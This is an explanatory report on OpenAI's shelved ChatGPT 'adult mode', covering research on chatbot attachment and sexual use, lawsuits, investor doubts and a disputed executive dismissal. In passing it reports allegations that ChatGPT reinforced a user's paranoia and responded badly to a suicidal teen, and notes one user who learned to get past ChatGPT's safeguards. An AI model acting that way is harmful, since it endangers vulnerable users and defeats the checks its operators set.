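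If the same share applied to the billion people who used ChatGPT each week by September 2026, that would be 1.5 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change substantially. The true number could be well below 1.5 million because of false alarms, or higher if many attached users never say anything that reveals their attachment.

ChatGPT still restricted erotica at the time, so the estimate can't show what adult mode would have done. An increase might also have been too small to notice in a company-wide figure. Suppose 20 million adults had used adult mode and it had made heightened attachment ten times as common among them, at 1.5%. Another 270,000 people would have been affected, but the rate across a billion users would have risen only from 0.15% to about 0.18%. To detect such an increase, OpenAI would have had to track adult-mode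 users separately.

OpenAI also reported that an update had cut ChatGPT's unsatisfactory responses to signs of emotional reliance by about 80%. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new model's responses complied with OpenAI's rules 97% of the time, up from 50%. These results measure ChatGPT's responses, not whether users become less attached to it.

Adult mode would also have made those rules harder to apply. In OpenAI's example of a good response, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers talking to AI that it is there to add to what other people offer, not to replace them. That reply is sensible from an assistant, but it would interrupt the fantasy if the user had asked ChatGPT to play their lover, and OpenAI would have had to decide how often ChatGPT should do that.

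### What experiments on companionship found

The research with MIT had two parts, and neither measured erotica. For the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support, in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. It focused on about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature. Most of them triggered most classifiers rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. Among the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations.

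The second part was a four-week trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished.

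People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. Critics of adult mode can use this finding most easily, but it has a serious weakness, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random and let people choose how long to use it. People having a bad month might have talked to ChatGPT more because of it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people better or worse off.

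In the randomised comparisons, people who typed became slightly more dependent than people who used either voice, at equal usage. This gives no reason to think that limiting adult mode to text would have prevented attachment. At average usage, people assigned personal conversations became slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything. That result helps OpenAI's case because it suggests that intimate subjects don't automatically produce dependence, although a daily prompt about gratitude is very different from erotic role-play.

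The trial's participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The harms that worried OpenAI's staff would be more likely in people who spend hours a day with a chatbot, and the trial included no such people.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested warmth more directly, in a month-long experiment that compared AI adjusted to be relationship-seeking with AI adjusted to be relationship-avoiding. The relationship-seeking version made people feel slightly better in the moment, by about 2.5 percentage points, but the benefit faded with repeated use. After a month it had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. This is evidence against large average effects in either direction, at least over a month. It is weaker evidence about the small group at greatest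 risk, since an average can hide a few people who are doing badly.

Whether a chatbot displaces anything valuable depends on what its user would otherwise do. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, though, texting a human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion. An erotic chat might therefore help a lonely person if it replaces an hour of YouTube, but probably not if it replaces an evening with friends.

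### Studies that include sexual use

The studies closest to adult mode are also the weakest at separating cause from effect. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use. In 23 entries, people described compulsive sexual use. Some valued getting exactly the scenario they wanted, and others liked exploring interests they would be ashamed to reveal to another person.

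The 23 entries come to about 7%, but that is not the rate of addiction among people who have erotic chats, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction. People who enjoyed an occasional erotic chat and thought no more about it would not appear. The entries do show that compulsive sexual use of chatbots happens. One person used ChatGPT for explicit stories and spent a lot of time learning to get past its safeguards, so OpenAI's restrictions had not prevented the problem in that case.

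Shen and colleagues also found no strong association between sexual use and any of the patterns of addiction they had identified, one of which was emotional attachment to a chatbot companion. That gives little support to the researchers' warning that sexual content deepens attachment, though 23 self-selected accounts are far too few to refute it. The accounts also don't settle whether users drift toward more extreme material. One person described moving from a filtered chatbot to an unfiltered one and losing control, but testing for a general drift would require following many users over time.

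The largest recent survey, *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), studied the use of romantic chatbots among young adults in relationships. It covered 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, according to a release carried by Utah Policy, and 15% of those dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Statement's *Frustrated Young Couples Turn to AI Romantic Partners* reports that 13% described romantic and sexual role-play, and that just over one in ten often generated explicit content. More than half of those who used the companions at least partly hid it from their partner.

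In a study published with the Institute for Family Studies, the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University reported that use of romantic AI companions was associated with less stable relationships and poorer communication. Chatbots may be displacing human relationships, as the staff feared, but an equally good explanation is that people in failing relationships turn to chatbots. The association also covers romantic companions in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sexual content.

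An earlier study from the same institute found that using companion apps and AI pornography was linked to more loneliness and a higher risk of depression. Over half of the men who used AI for sexual or romantic purposes reported signs of being at risk, according to Content Engine's *Virtual Valentines?*. This study does cover sexual material, but a single survey again can't show whether depressed men turn to chatbots for comfort or chatbots make men more depressed.

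Interviews give a more favourable picture. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), most of the young adults in romantic relationships with AI thought the relationships had been good for them. One said an AI companion had helped him through a painful break with a close friend, and another said hers had made it easier to keep taking medication. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on 30 interviews, found that the same systems intensified whatever emotional state people brought to them, with good results for some and bad for others. Both studies are about romance, which may not include sex. People who are happy with an AI partner may also be more willing to talk about it than people who gave one up.

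*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examines sexual role-play on Character.AI. Only 5% of the popular chatbots' descriptions were for non-intimate relationships, and most of the rest were either explicitly intimate or suggested the possibility. The study measures what people do on such a service and is good evidence of what they want from it, but it doesn't measure how they are affected afterwards.

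### What the lawsuits allege

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI, arguing that it was responsible for his death, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Axios also cites a Journal report about a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoia. The New York Times counted five lawsuits against OpenAI by late 2025. It is unclear how many are still pending or whether any has ended in a settlement or judgment.

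The parents' lawsuit doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused their son's death, and even if the chatbot played some part, OpenAI's liability would be a separate question. As reported, the claim isn't about erotic conversation, so it is only indirectly relevant to adult mode. If ChatGPT can respond badly to a suicidal person who has come to trust it, a sexual relationship might deepen that trust and make a bad response more dangerous. The council member who spoke of a "sexy suicide coach" seems to have been making this argument, which depends as much on how well ChatGPT handles a crisis as on the erotica.

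### How strong is the reply?

OpenAI estimates that more than 99.8% of ChatGPT's weekly users show no sign of heightened attachment. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a May 2026 poll, found that 27% of American adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 59% agreed that it gave them the support they needed, and 39% had found its advice on romantic or sexual problems helpful. However, advice about sex differs from erotica, and people who feel supported may not be better off a year later.

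Some evidence also suggests that loneliness comes before chatbot use. Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, surveyed 361 people and found that lonelier and more anxiously attached people were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans. That would produce a correlation between loneliness and chatbot use even if chatbots harmed nobody. But if lonely people are the most drawn to an erotic chatbot, its users will include an unusually high share of the people OpenAI's advisers were worried about.

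*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research on wellbeing, describes dependency and displacement as documented in some groups of users, but finds that nobody has yet measured how much of either chatbots cause across the population.

Supporters can add that adults are free to drink, gamble and watch pornography, all of which harm some of them. If a small risk to a minority justified a ban, very little would be legal. This is a strong argument against banning erotic chatbots, but a weaker one for OpenAI to launch one on a particular date, because people ought to have some idea of the size of a risk they accept. Psychiatric Times (2026) notes that there are no long-term data on the psychological harms of AI romance.

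Casinos let problem gamblers ban themselves, and OpenAI could have offered something similar, such as time limits that users set in advance. It could also have switched off erotic chats for people who showed signs of emotional reliance, but by then they would already be attached, and ending the attachment can hurt. According to Psychiatric Times, many people with AI partners report grief when they lose the partner to a paywall or a change of features. Limits that apply from the first day would avoid some of that distress, but they would annoy adults who didn't need them.

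### A study that would settle it

Research has yet to compare erotic chats with equally warm chats that contain no sex. Researchers could recruit adults who want adult mode and randomly assign them to one of three groups: ChatGPT with erotica, the same ChatGPT with romance and affection but no sex, or no companion chatbot. If both ChatGPT groups did equally badly compared with the third, companionship would be the problem, whereas if only the erotica group did worse, the problem would be sexual content. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a three-week trial of the companion app Replika, included a control group that didn't use AI, but it tested the effects of companionship rather than sexual content.

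The study would have to last many months to detect a drift to extreme content or the slow loss of friends. Researchers should measure loneliness beforehand to check whether lonely people fared worse than others, and should interview participants' partners as well as the participants.

Such a trial would also have to be large. If 0.15% of people show heightened attachment in a given week, researchers would expect to find one or two such people in a trial the size of MIT's. They would need roughly 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A trial that used questionnaires to score everyone's dependence on a scale would need far fewer people, but it would reveal less about the rare, severe cases that worried the council.

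OpenAI, which promised long-term research when it shelved the feature, is one of the few organisations that could recruit on that scale. It could have offered adult mode first to a random half of the verified adults who asked for it and agreed to take part, and compared them with those still waiting. A third group with access to romantic but not erotic chats would have separated the effect of erotica from that of companionship.

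## Why adult mode was dropped, and the dispute over Beiermeister's dismissal

OpenAI postponed adult mode twice before shelving it in late March 2026, and it gave a different reason each time. Press reports add motives that the company did not mention, chiefly investors' doubts and a general retreat from side projects. Beiermeister had been gone for nearly three months when OpenAI shelved the feature. There is much less public evidence about whether her objections had anything to do with her dismissal.

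### From a December launch to an indefinite hold

Altman originally promised adult mode for December 2025.

| Date of OpenAI's statement | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026 | It wanted better age prediction first |
| Early March 2026 | Postponed the launch with no new date | Other improvements mattered to more users |
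| Late March 2026 | Put the feature on hold indefinitely | It wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment |

An OpenAI spokesperson explained the early March delay to Alex Heath, the podcast co-host who had interviewed Simo a month before. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* reports that OpenAI would first make ChatGPT more intelligent, personal and proactive, which it called "a higher priority for more users right now". OpenAI still wanted to release adult mode, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* quotes the company as saying that "getting the experience right will take more time".

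That explanation was incomplete. According to Business Today, the Financial Times's sources later said OpenAI had delayed the release while people inside the company debated whether to scrap adult mode entirely. OpenAI may well have had more urgent work, but its statement gave customers no indication that the feature might never come out.

The Financial Times reported the indefinite hold on Thursday 26 March, according to Reuters' *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026), though The Next Web dates the report to 25 March. OpenAI confirmed the hold to the newspaper and said it would research the effects of explicit chats before making any decision about the product. The company cited a lack of hard data on those effects, according to Newser. When AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add", according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic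 chatbot*.

OpenAI described the plan as "on hold", which leaves room for a return, although several outlets reported in headlines that the company had dropped or buried it. OpenAI has not revived it. ChatGPT still restricted erotica in September 2026, and by early December the company had announced neither a launch date nor a final cancellation. Some of the people who would have judged a revival have also gone. Simo left her post in July, and the heads of ethics and safety announced their departures in August, Axios reported.

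ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched the same month, might even make adult mode easier to revive, because it separates the teenage chatbot more clearly from the adult one. Critics would certainly resist a revival. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) treats the teenage version as an admission that OpenAI knows its chatbot is harmful and leaves the harmful features on for adults.

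### Why investors objected

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web.

The Decoder put OpenAI's value in March 2026 at $730 billion. (The Next Web's figure of $300 billion matches a funding round from a year earlier.) At $730 billion, a scandal that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost shareholders $7.3 billion. If adult mode persuaded a million more people to pay $20 a month, it would bring in $240 million a year. If investors valued each dollar of annual revenue at $20, that would add $4.8 billion to the company's value, which is less than the scandal would cost, although the scandal might never happen. Ten million new subscribers would add $48 billion, far more than the $7.3 billion loss.

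Those numbers are invented, except for the valuation, but they show that the investors must have either expected adult mode to attract few new subscribers or feared a very damaging scandal. The expert on dating chatbots whom O'Brien quoted in October 2025 thought erotica would bring OpenAI "quick money". Both views could be right, because revenue that helps pay this year's bills can still be trivial compared with a valuation of hundreds of billions.

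The possible loss also looked larger in March than it had when Altman made his announcement. In the meantime, the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok had brought xAI threats of legal action and bans in some regions. TechSpot cites the scandal as a good reason for OpenAI's investors to worry. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web. In the week it shelved adult mode, the company listed those suits among the top risks to its business in an investor document. It was preparing to go public, possibly before the end of 2026, and buyers would study such risks closely.

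It is harder to establish how much the investors' doubts influenced the decision. The Next Web writes that they "may have been the decisive objection". heise online says that investors' criticism and internal resistance together were reportedly decisive, and Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) also credits both groups. None of these outlets quotes anyone who took part in the decision. It is also unclear how many investors complained, how much of the company they owned, and whether they complained before or after the early March delay.

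### The retreat from side projects

OpenAI announced the closure of Sora, its video generator, in the same week. The closure ended a three-year licensing agreement with Disney, which had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI but had not yet paid anything, according to The Next Web. OpenAI wanted to combine more of its products in a single "super app" and planned to move resources to robotics and software agents. The Financial Times reported that investors preferred the super app, which would combine ChatGPT with coding assistants and be sold to businesses. CSET's *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), a summary of an Axios article, links the change to growing competition in the industry.

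This explains the timing of the hold well. OpenAI's leaders had begun looking for projects to cut earlier that month, and Simo had warned staff against "side quests". It is less clear why they chose adult mode. The Next Web reports that Sora used vast computing resources relative to its revenue, so closing it would free up a lot of hardware. Adult mode was a text feature for a chatbot that OpenAI would keep running anyway, so shelving it would mainly save its team's time. TechSpot reports that the company planned to double its workforce to around 8,000, so it could presumably have spared a team for a feature it really wanted.

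OpenAI probably dropped adult mode because of problems with the feature itself. Engineers were struggling to allow erotica without ChatGPT also producing illegal scenarios, age prediction still misclassified too many minors as adults, and the Expert Council was unanimously opposed. Some employees doubted that an erotic chatbot suited a company whose stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. According to Business Today, a former senior employee told the Financial Times that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family" and that the issue had contributed to their leaving. No outlet identifies the speaker, so the remark can't be used as evidence of Beiermeister's views.

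But OpenAI had faced most of these problems for months. It told the Expert Council in January that it would go ahead anyway, and it could have kept paying to improve its filters and age checks. Most plausibly, the change of strategy forced OpenAI's leaders to consider which unfinished projects deserved more effort. Adult mode still needed a lot of work, and OpenAI's investors didn't expect much return from it. This is an inference from the timing and the reported complaints, because nobody involved in the decision has explained it publicly.

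### Did Beiermeister's arguments prevail?

Some of her reported worries also appear in accounts of why OpenAI shelved the feature. The Financial Times's sources mentioned the danger of exposing minors to explicit content, and the engineers' trouble with illegal material resembles her doubt about the filters. But other people could have reached the same conclusions without her, and no account describes her arguments changing the mind of anyone with power over the launch.

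OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January and told its Expert Council that month that it was pressing ahead with adult mode. That briefing is the best evidence that her objections had not changed the company's plans by the time she left. Either the executives in charge had not heard her objections, or they had heard them and decided to continue.

Her influence is more plausible in the December delay. Beiermeister still worked at OpenAI then, and Simo wanted better age prediction before the launch, which fits Beiermeister's doubt about teenagers. The internal debate about scrapping adult mode might also have begun while she was there, though the summaries of the Financial Times's report don't date it. But the problem with teenagers was obvious enough that Mark Cuban raised it on the day of Altman's announcement, so Simo probably didn't need a colleague to point it out.

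OpenAI said it put adult mode on indefinite hold because it wanted to know how explicit chats affect people's emotional attachments. That reason matches Beiermeister's reported objections less closely. OpenAI's researchers and the Expert Council are known to have raised that concern, but she is not known to have done so.

She may have had an indirect effect through the press. The Journal revealed on 10 February that a vice president had doubted the safeguards, and OpenAI postponed the launch about a month later. The article gave investors good reason to ask questions, but no source reports that any did so because of it, and the Grok scandal and the lawsuits had already given them plenty to worry about. OpenAI did what she had reportedly wanted, at least for the time being, but there is no direct evidence that it did so because of her.

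### The competing accounts of the dismissal

Beiermeister joined OpenAI in mid-2024. *OpenAI Executive Who Opposed 'Adult Mode' Fired for Sexual Discrimination* (Stephens, 2026) quotes a passage from the Journal's article that describes her as one of a wave of recruits from Meta who saw themselves as trying to change technology companies from the inside. She had been at OpenAI for about a year and a half when it dismissed her, after a leave whose dates and purpose the coverage doesn't give.

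OpenAI told Beiermeister it was firing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to the Journal's sources. Sex discrimination generally means treating someone worse because of their sex, which isn't the same as sexual harassment. The press summaries don't describe what she allegedly did.

She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI denied that her exit had anything to do with concerns she had raised there.

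The Journal's headline, which Stephens reproduces, says OpenAI fired her "for Sexual Discrimination", which implies that the discrimination took place. The article itself presents the charge as what OpenAI told her. Its first sentence, reprinted by The Currency, says OpenAI cut ties with her on that ground "after she voiced opposition" to AI erotica. "After" is accurate if the sources are right about the order of events, but many readers will take it to mean "because".

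Four months later, in an article about a game show, republished by the Greek news site To Vima, the Journal wrote that OpenAI "said the dismissal was based on allegations of sexual discrimination". The company's February statement, as the press quoted it, did not mention discrimination. OpenAI may have told the Journal more than the paper first quoted, or the Journal may have been condensing what its sources said OpenAI had told Beiermeister. If the June wording is exact, the company has publicly given discrimination as its reason, as Landymore wrote in February.

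It is also unclear who complained. TechCrunch writes that a male colleague accused her. The Journal says only that the alleged discrimination was against a male colleague, so someone else could have reported it. Neither OpenAI nor Beiermeister had answered TechCrunch's request for comment when it published.

Both statements could be true. Beiermeister denies that she discriminated against anyone, while OpenAI denies that her objections were the reason she left. Managers at OpenAI could have dismissed her over a false allegation that they sincerely believed. Alternatively, the allegation could be true and managers could have welcomed it as a way to remove a critic. Proving whether she discriminated against anyone would therefore not settle whether OpenAI retaliated against her.

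Commentators have accused OpenAI of punishing Beiermeister for opposing adult mode, but she does not make that accusation in the remarks the press quoted. Landymore called the dismissal "shady" and quoted the technology journalist Brian Merchant, who joked that executives had gained the power to fire anyone who criticised their wish to have sex with robots. Neither offered evidence about how OpenAI reached its decision.

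#### The women's mentoring programme

The programme Beiermeister started in early 2025 brought together women from different parts of OpenAI in small groups to discuss "career strategies", according to the Journal. Landymore calls the programme a "pertinent detail" and tells readers to read between the lines. He notes that the Trump administration was pressing companies over diversity schemes, and that OpenAI and some of its executives were close to the administration.

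He appears to suggest that somebody treated support for women as discrimination against men. No source reports a connection between the programme and the allegation. The programme had been running for most of a year before OpenAI dismissed her, and the reported allegation concerned one colleague rather than a policy that excluded men. The reporter may have mentioned the programme only to describe her work at the company.

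### What the order of events can show

If the Journal's sources are right, Beiermeister had already criticised adult mode when OpenAI dismissed her. This timing is weak evidence about OpenAI's motive. A head of product policy's job includes finding fault with planned products, so almost anyone dismissed from that job would have objected to something beforehand.

More precise dates would help show whether her dismissal was retaliation. If, for example, someone complained about her in September 2025 and she first criticised adult mode in November, the complaint could not have been a response to her criticism, though managers might still have punished her more harshly for criticising adult mode. If OpenAI instead began looking into her conduct a week after she first spoke up, there would be more reason for suspicion, but the complaint could still be genuine.

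OpenAI's treatment of other critics is slightly more informative. Researchers and other employees also criticised the plan, and no outlet reports that the company dismissed any of them for it. This counts a little against the idea that OpenAI was removing everyone who objected. The comparison isn't close, though, because Beiermeister was a vice president whose team would presumably have written the rules for adult mode, and she could have been a much bigger obstacle than a researcher.

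OpenAI's decision to drop adult mode doesn't support either side's account of Beiermeister's dismissal. Whether the company had proper grounds to dismiss her or retaliated against her doesn't depend on whether she was right about the feature.

### Which records would decide it

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The complaint, with its date | What she allegedly did, and whether the complaint came before her objections |
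| The findings of any investigation | How strong the evidence was, and whether she had a chance to answer it |
| Her own messages about adult mode | When she objected, to whom and how forcefully |
| Messages between the people who dismissed her | Whether adult mode came up in their discussions |
| OpenAI's decisions in similar cases | Whether it punished her more severely than others accused of comparable conduct |

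The decision-makers' messages are the most direct evidence of motive, but people rarely write down a motive they want to hide, so comparable cases are also useful. If OpenAI had given other managers a warning for similar conduct, it would have to explain why it dismissed Beiermeister.

A lawsuit could reveal such documents, since each side can usually demand relevant records from the other. No lawsuit by Beiermeister over her dismissal has become public. She may still dispute OpenAI's account, since people in her position often settle privately, go to confidential arbitration or decide that a case isn't worth the years it would take.

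Even if OpenAI had dismissed Beiermeister for opposing adult mode, she might have lost a lawsuit over it. American employers can usually dismiss an executive for opposing a lawful product, and legal protection mostly covers employees who report suspected lawbreaking. A warning that ChatGPT was producing illegal material would be more likely to be protected than a general objection to erotica. Whether the law would protect her remarks about child-exploitation content depends on exactly what she said and to whom.

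### The game show and Founders Fund

Beiermeister next appeared in public with Altman on *Mafia the Game*, a video series that Founders Fund launched in June 2026. In the series, founders and investors play a party game in which a secret "mafia" eliminates the other players, who try to identify its members. "If I get killed, I would be heavily suspicious of Ryan B," Altman said, and the other players laughed. Beiermeister replied that if she got killed, she would be heavily suspicious of "Sam A". Altman was knocked out early in the game.

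The exchange shows little more than that the two were willing to joke together on camera, since accusing other players is part of the game. Douglas Bernheim, an economist at Stanford University, told the Journal that people who play such games before an audience are "constantly signaling something" about themselves. Beiermeister and her former boss would both have had reason to look relaxed. Dotan (2026) reported in *Founders Fund's New Media Play* on 4 June that the firm had filmed the series "a few months back". The filming probably took place after OpenAI dismissed her, but it could have been before or after the Journal made the dispute public.

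In July 2026 she joined Founders Fund as a partner. Dotan notes that the firm invests in OpenAI, though there is no evidence that it was among the investors who questioned adult mode. By hiring her, its partners showed that they didn't consider the allegation disqualifying. They may have disbelieved it or cared more about her record at Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, and there is no sign that they had seen OpenAI's evidence. Her new job also gives her a financial reason not to criticize OpenAI in public, which makes her silence about adult mode even harder to interpret.
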